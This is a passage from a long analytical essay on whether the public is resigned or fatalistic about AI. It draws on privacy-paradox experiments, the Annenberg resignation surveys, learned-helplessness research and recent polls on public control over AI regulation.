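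Their example is the aftermath of the September 11 attacks in 2001. Trust in government rose to its highest level in forty years even as power moved from Congress towards the president and the military. They acknowledge that patriotism was a main cause of the rise, so the example does not show that people preferred the less accountable arrangement. But their general point could explain Ruth's behaviour without assuming that she despairs. She may have ignored the consultation because she thinks writing rules is the ministry's job.

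In Hibbing and Theiss-Morse's account of stealth democracy, however, people will leave decisions to others only if those others cannot exploit them for personal gain. An independent agency might meet this condition, but a company that writes the rules for its own product does not, nor does an official who hopes to work for that company. Their argument therefore offers very little support for letting AI companies regulate themselves.

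Advocates of participation reply that people avoid politics because of how it works now. In *Who Wants To Deliberate—And Why?* (2010), Neblo, Esterling and colleagues asked 404 Americans whether they would be more or less interested in getting involved if self-serving officials and special interests had less influence, and then if these groups had more. If Hibbing and Theiss-Morse were right, people would take part less in a cleaner system because they would no longer need to keep watch. Only 8% answered that way, while 62% said they would be more interested if politics were cleaner and less interested if it were dirtier. The remaining 30% gave the same answer to both questions.

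These were answers to hypothetical questions, and it is easy to say that one would be a better citizen in a better country. Neblo and colleagues therefore also studied how people responded to a real invitation to an online discussion with their member of Congress. The people least likely to take part in ordinary party politics were the most interested in deliberation. The researchers concluded that many people would settle for stealth democracy but would choose something better if they thought it was available, which makes their support for stealth democracy look rather like an adaptive preference. The results also pose a problem for the view that the public is angry, since most respondents expected corruption to make them less willing to engage in politics.

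Muhlberger (2018), in *Stealth Democracy*, goes further and links stealth-democracy beliefs to authoritarianism, a belief in unquestioning obedience to authority. In studies of organised discussions among 568 Pittsburgh residents and 99 young Canadians, authoritarian attitudes strongly predicted stealth-democracy beliefs, and taking part in the discussions reduced them. The reduction is the more useful finding here, because the wish to leave politics to others might deserve respect whatever its psychological source, but officials should be slow to treat it as permanent if a few hours of discussion can weaken it.

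All of this concerns governments, but private companies make many of the important decisions about AI, and Ruth cannot vote Altman out. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) says that people around the world should "democratically decide" the bounds and defaults of AI systems, and admits that the company did not yet know how to arrange this. Altman and Brockman wrote in 2026 that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. A company that promises the public such a decision must also care whether people think they can make one.

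### Where the four views part

Much of the dispute depends on whether resignation changes behaviour. Those who consider fatalism a threat are right only if resigned people vote, complain or organise less than others who are equally worried. Those who think the public is angry expect distrustful people to be at least as active as anyone else. If the public is right that it has little power, some withdrawal is sensible. A follower of Schumpeter would worry about withdrawal mainly if people stopped voting.

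The threat to oversight also depends on how common fatalism about AI is. If few people are fatalists, the threat is small for now, whatever companies have done to encourage fatalism.

Even widespread fatalism might not bias what regulators hear from the public. A representative survey would include some of the people who have given up, but relying on whoever chooses to write in might miss them. People who trust elections and agencies still have to explain how the agencies would learn what the public needs.

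Whether resigned users have consented is partly a moral question, and people who think the public really is powerless have the most reason to doubt that it has. Suppose Ruth clicks "accept" because she believes she has no alternative. If she is wrong, the company can at least point to the alternative she missed. If she is right, her click is weaker evidence that she agreed. A defender of strong agencies could answer that the law should make the terms fair whether or not she agrees to them, but that argument would no longer rely on her consent to justify the terms.

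## What privacy research found about resignation and behaviour

Since at least 2000, long before anyone studied fatalism about AI, researchers have compared what people say about privacy with what they do. If resignation keeps people from acting, this research is the most likely place to find evidence of it. But much of the work set out to explain the privacy paradox, the gap between people's stated concern about privacy and their behaviour. Experimenters usually recorded what personal information people gave away without asking whether they thought protecting it would work.

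### Pizza for friends' email addresses

In *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*, Athey, Catalini and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment they first reported in 2017. As thousands of students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology signed up for a digital wallet, the researchers asked them for their friends' email addresses and offered some students pizza in return. The offer sharply reduced the share who protected their friends' privacy.

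The experiment also examined how students handled their own data. The researchers listed the wallets in random order, and the order affected which one students adopted, often against their stated privacy preferences. Reassuring but irrelevant information also made students more willing to give up data. Telling them more about the privacy trade-offs did not bring their choices closer to their stated preferences.

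Because the pizza offer was randomly assigned, it must have caused the difference. Resignation is a poor explanation for that difference, since a student who believed that nothing could keep her friends' addresses private would have had no reason to protect them even without the offer. The students who changed their behaviour apparently valued protecting the addresses, but less than they valued the pizza. Resignation might still explain why some students gave up the addresses without being offered pizza.

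*The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (Solove, 2021) describes a German experiment in which Beresford, Kübler and Preibusch had people buy a DVD from one of two shops. Both shops asked for a name, postal address and email address. One also asked for a date of birth and monthly income, and the other for a year of birth and favourite colour. When the shop that asked about income charged one euro less, nearly all the buyers chose it, although 75% had said they had a very strong interest in data protection. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) reports that buyers showed no preference when the two shops charged the same.

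The result at equal prices is harder to explain. Choosing the shop that asked for less information would have cost no more and kept the buyer's income off one more form. A resigned buyer might have thought that companies already knew her income. But an indifferent buyer would have behaved the same way, and so would one in a hurry who never compared the forms.

Strahilevitz and Kugler surveyed people about Gmail, which then scanned the content of users' emails. Respondents rated the scanning 7.63 out of 10 for intrusiveness, but only about 35% would pay for a service without it, and half of those would pay no more than $15 a year. Solove cites this among the evidence for the privacy paradox, but refusing to pay is ambiguous, because a person may think the scanning is wrong and also that she shouldn't have to pay a company to stop it.

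The price people put on privacy also depends on how the researcher asks. In an experiment that Cofone discusses, people wanted on average more than five times as much money to let their information become public as they would pay to keep it private. For other goods the gap is usually about threefold. People seem to value privacy more when they think they still have it. Resignation could therefore affect behaviour, because someone who believes her data is already gone has little reason to pay to protect it, but the experiment did not test this.

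### Does worry predict behaviour?

People's privacy concerns are linked to what they do, though a few striking experiments can give the impression that they have no effect. *Online privacy concerns and privacy management* (Baruh, Secinti and Cemalcilar, 2017) combined 166 studies from 34 countries, with 75,269 participants. As the privacy paradox would predict, worried people were no less likely than others to use social networks. But they were less likely to use online services in general, shared less information and took more steps to protect themselves. Except for information sharing, concern was linked about as strongly to what people did as to what they intended to do.

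The finding on social networks may reflect how hard they are to leave. A worried person can shop somewhere else, but her friends may all be on the same network. People who knew more about privacy also did more to protect it, which fits poorly with the idea that understanding the system mainly convinces people that resistance is useless.

A later meta-analysis by Yu and colleagues (2020) concluded that the paradox does exist. *Does the privacy paradox exist?*, a published comment on it, disputes both the results and the logic. Yu and colleagues relied on finding no significant direct effect of concern on disclosure, but failing to detect an effect does not show that there is none. The direct effect also excludes any influence that works through intention. If concern makes people intend to disclose less, and that intention leads them to disclose less, the direct effect may be almost zero even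 though concern changed what people did.

Most such studies measure concern and behaviour without changing either, so neither side can tell from its figures what causes what. *Understanding Information Privacy Concerns*, which draws on 305 empirical papers, identifies six variables that researchers have proposed as both causes and consequences of concern. Someone may take precautions because she is worried, or become worried after learning what the precautions are for.

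Solove thinks the privacy paradox is a mistake in reasoning. Telling a pollster that you value privacy states a general attitude, while giving a shop your date of birth is a decision about the risk of one disclosure in one setting. The two can differ without contradiction, just as a person can value her health and still eat cake. People who share data with a shop also haven't given up all privacy, since they may still expect the shop not to publish it.

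Solove disagrees with people who infer from the public's behaviour that it doesn't care about privacy and that regulation should be weaker. California's privacy law, for example, gives residents the right to find out what data a company has collected about them and to stop the company selling it. Using these rights with every company would be an endless task, so most people won't do it, and opponents of regulation can then cite that as evidence that people don't want privacy. Solove regards resignation as a rational response to an impossible task.

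His argument works well against the DVD experiment, in which the buyers had expressed only a general interest in data protection, but less well where the concern matches the behaviour. Acquisti and Grossklags found that, among people highly concerned about the collection of identifying details such as their name and address, 87.5% had signed up for a loyalty card with their real details. Of those particularly worried about credit-card fraud and identity theft, only 25.9% used credit alerts. Both groups were worried about a specific risk, rather than privacy in general, and most people in them did not take an obvious precaution against it. The card may have been worth the risk to those who signed up, however, and some people may not have known that credit alerts existed.

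Cofone proposes that people disclose data because they can't tell how likely disclosure is to harm them, rather than because they are careless or resigned. He contrasts this with temptation, in which people know they will regret a disclosure but give too much weight to the immediate reward. Both accounts can explain a single disclosure, but they predict different preferences about future choices. People who expect to be tempted should want to commit themselves in advance, as a dieter might by not keeping biscuits in the house, while people who are unsure of the risk should want to remain free to change their minds as they learn more.

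In an online field experiment, Cofone let people choose between commitment and flexibility, each at a price. They favoured flexibility, which supports the uncertainty explanation. Uncertainty is also a reason for inaction that surveys of resignation can easily miss. If Ruth doesn't know whether her client notes will ever resurface, she may put off doing anything about the new terms without having decided that nothing would work.

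The three works recommend different remedies. Cofone wants companies to disclose more about what they do with data, and people to have a right to withdraw it later. Athey and colleagues think notices are unlikely to help, since extra information did not change what the students in their study did. These positions can be reconciled, because a student can learn from a notice what a company does with her data today, but not what will happen to it in ten years. A right to withdraw the data would help her even if nobody could predict that. Solove wants the law to regulate how organisations use, keep and pass on information, rather than relying on notices or individual choices.

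### Measuring resignation directly

The best-known attempt to count resigned people is a 2015 telephone survey of 1,506 American internet users by Turow, Hennessy and Draper, in *The Tradeoff Fallacy*. Interviewers asked people whether they agreed with a series of statements, read in random order. Two of the statements were about what marketers could learn about the person online. One began "I want to have control" and the other began "I've come to accept that I have little control". The 58% who agreed with both were counted as resigned.

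The researchers also tested the advertising industry's claim that people knowingly trade data for benefits. They asked whether three such exchanges were acceptable, including a shop monitoring what customers do online in return for free Wi-Fi. Only 4% accepted all three, and 21% accepted them on average. Yet 43% said they would let a supermarket record everything they bought in exchange for discounts.

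The researchers concluded that much of this willingness came from resignation more than from belief in a fair exchange. Turow and Draper, with other colleagues, repeated the main questions in the 2022 survey that classed 74% of Americans as resigned. The two surveys compare as follows.

| | 2015 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Want control over what marketers learn | 84% | 91% |
| Say they have little control | 65% | 79% |
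| Agree with both, and so count as resigned | 58% | 74% |
| Would take the supermarket's deal | 43% | 47% |
| Resigned, among those who would take it | 57% | 81% |
| Believe in such trade-offs, among those who would take it | 32% | 50% |

These figures do little to support the researchers, because most people were resigned whether or not they took the deal. In 2015, 57% of those who took it were resigned, compared with 58% of everyone in the survey. Turow and colleagues acknowledged this. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, they put the link between resignation and accepting the supermarket's offers at −0.01, so knowing that someone was resigned didn't help predict whether she would give up her data. The link for belief in trade-offs was 0.56, though some link is to be expected because the trade-off statements and the supermarket question covered very similar things.

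The 2022 figures support the theory more. They imply that about 51% of resigned people would take the deal, compared with about 34% of the rest. This comparison doesn't account for income, education or other ways the two groups might differ, but it is the first sign in these surveys that resigned people might behave differently. It doesn't show that they act out of resignation rather than a belief in trade-offs, because some people have both. If 81% of those who took the deal were resigned and 50% believed in trade-offs, at least 31% must have been both.

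Fewer people also accepted the offer when interviewers told them what the supermarket would infer from their shopping. In 2015, acceptance fell from 43% to 33% if the supermarket would infer whether they tended to buy low-fat food, to 21% if it would infer their family's health, and to 19% if it would infer their race or ethnic background. More than half the sample was resigned, so many resigned people must have refused at least some of these offers and still thought that a single disclosure could make a difference.

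### Has resignation increased?

The Annenberg School for Communication's *Americans Don't Understand What Companies Can Do With Their Personal Data* presents the change from 58% to 74% as a large increase in resignation. Sampling error can't explain a 16-point difference, since each survey's margin of error was about three points. But in 2015 everyone answered by telephone, while in 2022 all but 95 of the 2,014 respondents answered online, and people may admit to different things when talking to an interviewer.

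The wording seems to have changed too. In the 2023 report's results table, people agree that they have "come to believe" they have little control, although the report's text still quotes the older "come to accept". This small difference matters because a person can believe that she has little control without accepting it. Someone furious with advertisers might reject the old statement and agree with the new one, so some of the apparent increase in resignation could be anger.

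A more basic weakness is that the classification depends almost entirely on whether people think they have control, since nine in ten Americans say they want it. Someone who thinks she lacks control may be right, and thinking so is not the same as giving up. In the 2022 survey, only 46% agreed that trying to protect their data made no difference, so at least 27% of the sample must have counted as resigned without agreeing with that statement.

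Turow and colleagues found other signs that people hadn't given up. 69% trusted themselves to make the right decisions about their data, although 80% weren't sure they were taking the right steps to protect it. And 73% said they didn't have time to keep up with ways of controlling what companies knew. Lacking time is different from lacking hope, and busy people might act if protecting their data were quicker.

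The surveys offer some support for the view that resignation comes from understanding the system. In 2015, interviewers asked people whether 13 statements about data and pricing were true or false. One was about whether a pharmacy needs permission to sell information about the over-the-counter drugs a customer buys (it does not). The more statements people judged correctly, the more likely they were to be resigned. Better-informed people were also more willing to give data to the supermarket, but knowledge made less difference among resigned people than among everyone else.

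The 2022 survey used a harder test with 17 statements, and 77% of respondents got no more than nine right. About 74% of them were resigned, compared with about 77% of those who did better, so the gap had nearly disappeared, at least with people divided this crudely. Resignation still differed clearly by education. Of people with more than a bachelor's degree, 84% were resigned, compared with 70% of those who had not gone beyond high school. Resignation was also more common among people earning at least $100,000 a year (82%) than among those earning $30,000 or less (65%).

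People with degrees and high incomes usually have more means of protecting themselves, including money for lawyers and paid services, so inability is unlikely to explain why they are the most resigned. They may have learned how little these means achieve, or they may deal more with companies that collect data. This pattern is mildly reassuring for oversight, since educated and wealthy Americans also tend to participate more in politics. That suggests that believing one has little control over data isn't enough to silence people.

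### Cynicism and fatigue

For *What Can I Really Do?* (2016), Hargittai and Marwick held focus groups with young American adults about online privacy. Participants understood the risks, cared about them and took at least some precautions on social media. But they felt that once they had shared information, it was out of their control. They blamed this partly on companies' opaque practices and partly on other people, because a friend can post a photograph that its subject has chosen not to share.

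Participants took precautions where they could affect the outcome, such as controlling which acquaintances saw a post, and were pessimistic about the rest. Many of them would have appeared resigned in a survey only about advertisers, but might have appeared careful in one about their privacy settings. People can be digitally resigned in one part of their lives and not in another, so measuring resignation in one part is an unreliable guide to the rest.

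Hoffmann and colleagues' idea of privacy cynicism implies a stronger prediction about behaviour, since it describes people to whom protection seems pointless. Choi, Park and Jung (2018) tested a similar idea in *The role of privacy fatigue in online privacy behavior*. They adapted research on burnout at work to define privacy fatigue as emotional exhaustion combined with cynicism. In a survey of 324 internet users, fatigue was more strongly related to privacy behaviour than concern was.

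This is better evidence for the theory than the 2015 supermarket question. The two findings may differ because Choi and colleagues asked about weariness, while the Annenberg researchers asked about control. A person can calmly believe that she has little control and still refuse a bad deal, but someone who is tired of the subject may click whatever makes the question go away. If so, exhaustion may do more than a sense of powerlessness to stop people from protecting themselves.

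But Choi and colleagues surveyed people only once, so inaction could also be causing cynicism. Someone who has accepted every cookie banner for ten years may come to think that protecting her privacy is pointless because that belief makes her past choices easier to live with. To show that cynicism causes inaction, researchers would have to change how much control people believe they have, without changing how hard it is to protect their privacy, and then record what they do. The next best option, following the same people for several years, would show whether they became cynical before they stopped taking precautions, but something else, such as a data breach, could still have caused both.

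### When saying no takes one tap

Resigned people want control over their data, so we would expect them to use an easy, effective privacy tool once they believe it works, and people who don't care about privacy to ignore it.

Apple created something close to this test in April 2021, when it began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites. Users can refuse with one tap. In the first weeks, the analytics company Flurry estimated that only about 4% of American users were allowing tracking. Firms that measured acceptance in other ways reported considerably higher figures, but they still found that a great many people refused.

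iPhones had long had a setting that limited tracking for advertising, and most owners had left it alone. It is unlikely that so many people came to value privacy in the spring of 2021. What changed was that Apple put the question in front of them and made the refusal easy. This counts against the advertisers' claim that people had accepted tracking as a fair exchange, and it fits the view that earlier inaction was a reasonable response to a tedious task with an uncertain reward.

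The response to the iPhone tracking prompt is weaker evidence about resignation in particular. Refusing had no visible downside for users, so a person might have tapped the button without believing it would work or caring much whether it did. The word "track" is also off-putting, and more users might have accepted an offer to make advertisements more relevant. The iPhone owners who had ignored the old setting may have been unaware of it rather than resigned.

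The DVD buyers also showed no preference for a free way to protect themselves. But they could discover it only by comparing two order forms, while iPhone users had to answer a direct question before continuing. The MIT students' choices likewise changed with the order in which the wallets appeared. The large effect of such small differences in presentation suggests that many people are neither convinced that nothing will help nor set on protecting their data, since presentation should matter little to either group.

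Browser signals reduce the effort further. When a person turns on Global Privacy Control, her browser sends every site she visits a request not to sell or share her data, and California requires companies covered by its privacy law to comply. Counting these signals would not show how many people want this protection, because some browsers send them by default. From January 2027, California will require browser makers to offer such a signal. The number of people who choose to turn it on will be a better measure, provided browsers make the setting easy to find.

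In January 2026, California also opened a platform that lets residents send a single deletion request to every registered data broker. Data brokers buy and sell information about people they have no direct dealings with, and there are hundreds of them. Californians previously had to find and write to each one, which is the sort of endless task Solove had in mind. Brokers did not have to start processing requests until August, so people who signed up in the first months did so before there was any sign that the platform would work.

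Sign-ups to the platform are a stricter test than refusals on an iPhone, because a resident has to hear about the platform, prove that she lives in the state and enter her details. But low use could mean that people are indifferent, have never heard of it, or don't expect brokers to obey. To tell these apart, researchers could inform a random sample of Californians about the platform, ask them the two Annenberg questions, and see who files a request. If resigned people signed up less often than others who were equally worried, resignation would explain at least some of their inaction. If they signed up as often or more, the obstacle would probably have been the work involved.

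## Whether learned helplessness is the right explanation

In the experiments on learned helplessness, animals stopped trying to escape even when escape had become easy. A resigned person who ignored a privacy tool that worked would resemble them. If resignation about data or AI is like this, people given real influence may still not use it. If people are instead resigned because they judge that acting is not worth the trouble, they should start to act once it is.

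### The dogs and the students

Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, divided 24 dogs into three groups of eight. They strapped each dog in the first group into a hammock and gave it 64 electric shocks, which it could end by pressing a panel with its head. Dogs in the second group received shocks of the same average length, but pressing the panel did nothing. The third group received no shocks. Since the first two groups had the same exposure, any later difference between them had to come from whether the dogs could end the shocks themselves.

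A day later, the researchers put each dog in a box with two compartments and a shoulder-high barrier between them. The lights dimmed, and ten seconds later a shock came through the floor. The dog could end the shock, or avoid it, by jumping the barrier. Six of the eight dogs that had lacked control failed to escape on at least nine of their ten trials. When the researchers tested those six again a week later, five failed every time.

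Some of these dogs occasionally jumped the barrier and ended the shock, but then went back to enduring it. Seligman and Maier concluded that the dogs had learned that nothing they did made a difference, and that this made it harder for them to learn when something did. In a second experiment, dogs that had escaped shocks in the box before receiving shocks they couldn't stop did not become passive. They also pressed the useless panel more than dogs without that earlier experience did.

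In *Locus of Control and Learned Helplessness*, Hiroto (1974) adapted the design for 96 psychology students, using a loud tone instead of shocks. Some students could stop the tone with a button, some had a button that did nothing, and the rest skipped this stage. All of them then had 18 trials in which they could stop the tone by sliding a knob to the correct end. The results resembled those for the dogs.

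| | Had control | Had no control | No earlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs that failed at least nine of ten trials | 0% | 75% | 12.5% |
| Average share of trials that students failed | 13% | Over 50% | 11% |

Hiroto did not match the students' exposure as carefully. Those with the useless button heard five seconds of noise on each trial, while those with a working button heard an average of 1.4 seconds. But both groups rated the noise about equally unpleasant, so extra stress is less likely to explain the difference.

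Before the knob task, Hiroto told half the students that stopping the tone depended on their skill, and the other half that it was a guessing game controlled by the experimenter. The second group responded more slowly and prevented the tone about half as often, but they were no less likely to stop it once it began. Hearing that someone else was in charge weakened the students' efforts without making them give up, which is a small piece of evidence about the effects of inevitability claims.

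Hiroto and Seligman (1975) found that helplessness could carry over to a different kind of task. Students who had heard noise they couldn't stop did worse at anagrams, and students who had worked on insoluble problems were worse at escaping noise. Explaining AI fatalism as learned helplessness requires a similar effect, so that experience with cookie banners could affect how someone responds to a government consultation, but those situations are much less alike than the noise and anagram tasks.

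### How people explain their failures

A student whose button doesn't stop the noise may decide that nobody could stop it, or that other students could but she can't. *Learned Helplessness in Humans* (Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale, 1978) pointed out that the original theory did not distinguish these beliefs. It called the first universal helplessness and the second personal helplessness. People with either belief may stop trying, but only those who think the failure is personal lose self-esteem.

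Abramson and colleagues argued that the effects also depend on whether people think the cause is permanent and how much of their lives they think it affects. Suppose Ruth does send a consultation reply and nothing comes of it. If she decides that she is bad at arguing, she may stop writing to anyone about anything. If she decides that she doesn't understand AI, she may still answer a consultation on tax. If she blames a minister who had already made up his mind, she can still try again under the next one. If she decides that governments never listen, her self-esteem wouldn't suffer, but she might never write to one again.

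Fatalism about AI is closest to universal helplessness, since a fatalist thinks the whole public is powerless. The 1978 theory therefore predicts that fatalists will be passive without thinking less of themselves. It also predicts that their passivity will spread to other subjects only if they blame their powerlessness on something broader than AI.

The theory of learned helplessness does not require people to be wrong about their lack of control. Abramson and colleagues wrote that someone who is passive because she believes she has no control is helpless whether or not the belief is accurate. Their example of universal helplessness is a father who gives up trying to save his child from incurable leukaemia. Anyone who calls the public helpless, and means that people underestimate their power, therefore needs separate evidence that they underestimate it.

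Some of the treatments they proposed for depression would be troubling as public policy. One was to help patients accept that a goal is unattainable and give it up. That may be kind to someone who cannot have what she wants, but a government that did the same to citizens who wanted control over AI would be encouraging adaptive preferences.

### What Maier and Seligman changed their minds about

In 2016, Maier and Seligman reversed their theory of learned helplessness. They now hold that passivity is an unlearned reaction to prolonged bad events and that animals learn that they have control. On this view, the other dogs were protected because they had learned that they could do something, while the passivity of the dogs with the useless panel was unlearned.

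The evidence comes mainly from rats that can stop a shock to the tail by turning a wheel. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) explains that uncontrollable shock strongly activates serotonin-producing cells in the brainstem, which leads to passivity and fear. When a rat detects that its own action ends the shock, part of its prefrontal cortex inhibits those cells. When researchers tested this by switching off the prefrontal region in rats that had control, the rats still learned to turn the wheel but afterwards behaved as if they had never had control. When researchers activated the region in rats that had no control, those rats later escaped normally.

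The original theory implies that a helpless person needs to unlearn a discouraging lesson, whereas the new one implies that she lacks experience of acting effectively. If the new theory is right, telling her that she has more influence than she thinks might do little. The benefits of experiencing control can last. Rats that had control over shocks in adolescence were still protected 56 days later, as adults.

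Beliefs still matter. Baratta and colleagues recommend that therapy aim at "better thinking, not better habits", because control protected rats only when they learned it through brain circuits that track whether an action causes a result. Female rats turned the wheel as efficiently as males but gained no protection, apparently because they relied on habit circuits. They were protected when researchers shifted them to the other circuits. In an older study of people, *Learned helplessness, depression, and the attribution of failure* (1976), depressed participants did much better at anagrams when they blamed earlier failures on the difficulty of the problems instead of their own incompetence.

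Succeeding and understanding that one's own action was the reason seems to help most. Someone who rejects cookies by reflex on every website has a little control but may learn nothing from it. Ruth might learn more from a single letter showing which sentence of a draft rule the ministry had changed because of her reply. But applying findings from rats to consultations is a large extrapolation, and *Is Learned Helplessness Learned*, a 2021 commentary, argues that the evidence for the reversal itself is not yet sufficient.

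The newer theory also fits resignation about data less well than the old one, because it concerns prolonged distress and people rarely notice a company collecting their data. In rats, the effects of uncontrollable shock usually last only two or three days, which Baratta and colleagues attribute to a temporary change in receptors on the serotonin cells. Ruth has disliked her software company's terms for much longer. A lasting belief about companies or governments, of the kind the 1978 theory describes, explains her behaviour better than the after-effects of stress.

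### Which parts fit privacy and AI

To show that resignation about privacy or AI is learned helplessness in the original sense, researchers would need to find that people had repeatedly tried and failed to change something, then remained passive in a setting where action would work.

Privacy researchers have measured feelings of helplessness better than the past experiences behind them. Cho (2021), in *Privacy helplessness on social media*, surveyed 589 American Facebook users and divided privacy helplessness into three parts: how people felt, whether they thought they had control, and whether they had lost the motivation to act. People who had lost motivation tended to take fewer steps to protect their privacy, while those who believed they lacked control tended to take more, as long as that belief didn't reduce their motivation.

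This result may help explain why the Annenberg surveys' counts of resigned people predict so little about what those people do. Cho found that believing one lacks control can go with either action or inaction. A person who thinks Facebook is out of control might delete her old posts for that reason. She closely resembles the dogs in the learned helplessness experiments only if she has also lost the will to try.

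The same survey found that helplessness was related to the perceived drawbacks of protecting oneself and the perceived rewards of doing nothing. A sensible person would weigh both, so part of what the survey measured as helplessness may be a reasonable decision not to act. It may also be an excuse, since someone who wants to keep an app has a motive for deciding that protection is useless. Cho (2024), in *The interplay of rational evaluation and motivated reasoning in privacy helplessness*, examined both possibilities together in surveys of 660 Facebook users and a second group who used mobile apps. Learned helplessness requires a history of failed attempts, but neither a reasonable decision nor an excuse does.

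UXmatters' *Learned Helplessness in AI-Assisted Work* (2026), an article for designers, gives the clearest description of such a history with AI. It describes people whose AI tools at work keep making the same choices whatever the user prefers, with no way to change them, until the users stop treating the tools as something they can shape. This closely matches the early stages of the experiments, but the article argues from design practice rather than measurement. It also doesn't show what these users would do if they were given a working control.

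Research on helplessness and AI is mostly about studying. *Academic self-perceptions and AI use among health professions students* proposes that students who expect their own efforts to fail may hand their work to AI. These students feel helpless about passing exams and may have no view about who governs AI. *The psychological mechanisms and behavioral determinants of academic integrity* (2026) acknowledges that direct evidence connecting learned helplessness with AI use "remains limited".

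*Suspicious of AI?* (2025) comes closer to the subject by asking people whether AI makes them feel powerless, but its questions don't measure how that feeling arose. *Mechanisms underlying university students' perceived AI threat* (2026) proposes that good experiences with AI tools strengthen students' sense of control over AI's development. Even if they do, that sense of control could be mistaken, because a student who learns to get good answers from a chatbot gains no say in what its developer builds next.

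The German pupils in Siebold and colleagues' study had at least tried repeatedly to limit their screen time, though they then switched the limits off. But these were failures of self-control, which don't show whether a pupil can influence a law. Ruth has never written to a ministry about AI, so she has no failed attempt of her own to learn from. If hearing about other people's failures is enough to make her helpless, "learned helplessness" means little more than low external efficacy, the belief that institutions won't respond.

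### Improve the odds and see who acts

When action is unlikely to succeed, a person with learned helplessness and one who judges the odds realistically may behave the same way. Researchers can distinguish them by making action more likely to succeed and seeing whether people begin to act.

Hew and Bramley's *Causal inference and learned helplessness* (2026) used an online game in which 93 players could move either of two sliders to keep a third inside a target zone. Players lost a point for each move and gained five for each short interval the third slider spent in the zone. For the first three rounds, some players' moves had weak and erratic effects. For the last three, everyone had the same reliable control, but the players who had started with little control still made fewer moves. Neither the accuracy of players' beliefs about what caused what nor the amount of control they reported helped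 predict how often they acted.

Those players became less active but did not give up altogether. Some passivity after the change was also reasonable, since a player who has had three bad rounds has reason to expect a fourth. *When Control Slips Away* describes a similar pattern, in which people exposed to uncontrollable stress did not adjust their behaviour when rewards changed, while other participants did.

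To test this fairly outside the laboratory, researchers would therefore have to tell people that the odds had improved and give them time to find out for themselves. Suppose the ministry began revising its drafts in response to replies, and a random half of the country's bookkeepers were told this, with examples. If the bookkeepers in that half who had thought replying pointless now replied about as often as others who were equally worried about AI, their pessimism was probably a judgement about the old procedure. If they believed the ministry and had time to write but still did not, helplessness would be a better explanation. The case for helplessness would be stronger if the silence were most common among people whose earlier replies had achieved nothing, or if some people got a draft changed once and then never tried again, as some of the dogs jumped the barrier once and then stopped trying.

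Nobody has tested whether people who feel resigned about AI would try to influence AI policy if doing so became easy. For privacy, the closest test is the iPhone tracking prompt. Many people refused tracking as soon as it took one tap, which is not what learned helplessness would predict.

The psychologist Albert Bandura explained in 1977 why the remedies differ, in a passage that Abramson and colleagues quote. People who doubt their own ability need to develop skills and confidence, while those who are confident but expect no response need their surroundings to change so that their skills are of some use. If Ruth doubts herself, her professional association could help her write a reply and show her what the reply achieved, but coaching would not help if the ministry ignored what she sent.

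Mistaking realists for helpless people is probably the more harmful error. A campaign urging people to respond to a consultation that nobody read would give them the experience of useless effort that, according to the original theory, teaches helplessness. If the ministry made the opposite error and improved the consultation for people who were in fact helpless, few of them might use it at first, but those who did would have a chance of succeeding. A ministry that doesn't know which problem it has should therefore fix the consultation before trying to restore people's confidence.

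## Whether fatalism about AI is forming

Learned helplessness and a realistic view of the odds both matter to oversight only if many people feel powerless over AI. Pollsters have asked Americans and Britons about AI many times since the summer of 2025. Their questions covered several different topics and hardly any were about fatalism, although the headline figures can look like mass fatalism.

Some surveys have covered how much power people think they have over AI. Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025), in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, reported a survey by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, on how much control Americans thought they had over AI in their own lives. Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026) covered the broader question of whether people felt they had a say in how companies and government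 develop and regulate AI. Refusing to use chatbots gives a person some control over AI in their own life, but no say in the law.

Other questions were about institutions. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), also for Pew, asked whether people had confidence in the government to regulate AI, and Diffusion.Au's *UK Compass* covered British trust in the government's ability to control it. Several more polls asked whether people wanted tighter rules. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reported results from the spring in *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) and from a summer survey in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* and the Associated Press reported further polls that summer and autumn.

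| What the question measures | Who asked, when, and how many people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived control | Kennedy and colleagues, US, June 2025, 5,023 | 57% have little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives; 61% want more control over how it is used |
| Perceived say | Verasight, US, May 2026, 1,000 | 78.4% think they have little or no say over AI's development and regulation |
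| Confidence in regulators | Gottfried and colleagues, US, February 2026, 5,119 | 67% have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI (62% in 2024) |
| | Diffusion.Au, UK, November–December 2025, 2,774 | 80% distrust the government's ability to control AI |
| Demand for rules | Annenberg Public Policy Center, US, February–March 2026, 1,330 | 65% say the government has done too little to regulate AI |
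| | Annenberg Public Policy Center, US, June–July 2026, 1,320 | 68% say the same |
| | Rutgers, US, July–August 2026, 5,154 | 59% want strict regulation; 25% want minimal regulation |
| | Associated Press, US, October 2026 | About 80% say it is very or extremely important that the government keep AI under human control |
| | Diffusion.Au, UK, as above | 85% want stronger laws |
| Belief in inevitability | None of these | Not asked |

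### How many people are resigned?

A person is resigned only if she wants control and believes she can't have it. Among Americans, 61% want more control over AI in their lives and 57% say they have little or none. These may be largely different people, so the two figures don't show that more than half of Americans are resigned.

Of every 100 adults, 61 said they wanted more control and 57 said they lacked it. The share who hold both attitudes could be anywhere from 18% to 57%. It would be 18% if the 39 who did not say they wanted more control and the 43 who did not say they lacked it were all different people, and 57% if everyone who said they lacked control also wanted more. If the two answers were unrelated, it would be about 35%.

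Pew broke down each answer by age, race, education and party, but did not publish the share of people who gave both answers. The age figures narrow the possible range for that share a little.

| Age | Little or no control | Want more control | Possible share with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 42% | 59% | 1–42% |
| 30–49 | 50% | 60% | 10–50% |
| 50–64 | 61% | 66% | 27–61% |
| 65 and over | 74% | 59% | 33–59% |

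Among the oldest group, 74% lack control but only 59% want more, so at least 15% lack control without saying they want more and therefore aren't resigned. They make up about 3% of all adults, and excluding them lowers the maximum share of adults who could be resigned from 57% to roughly 54%.

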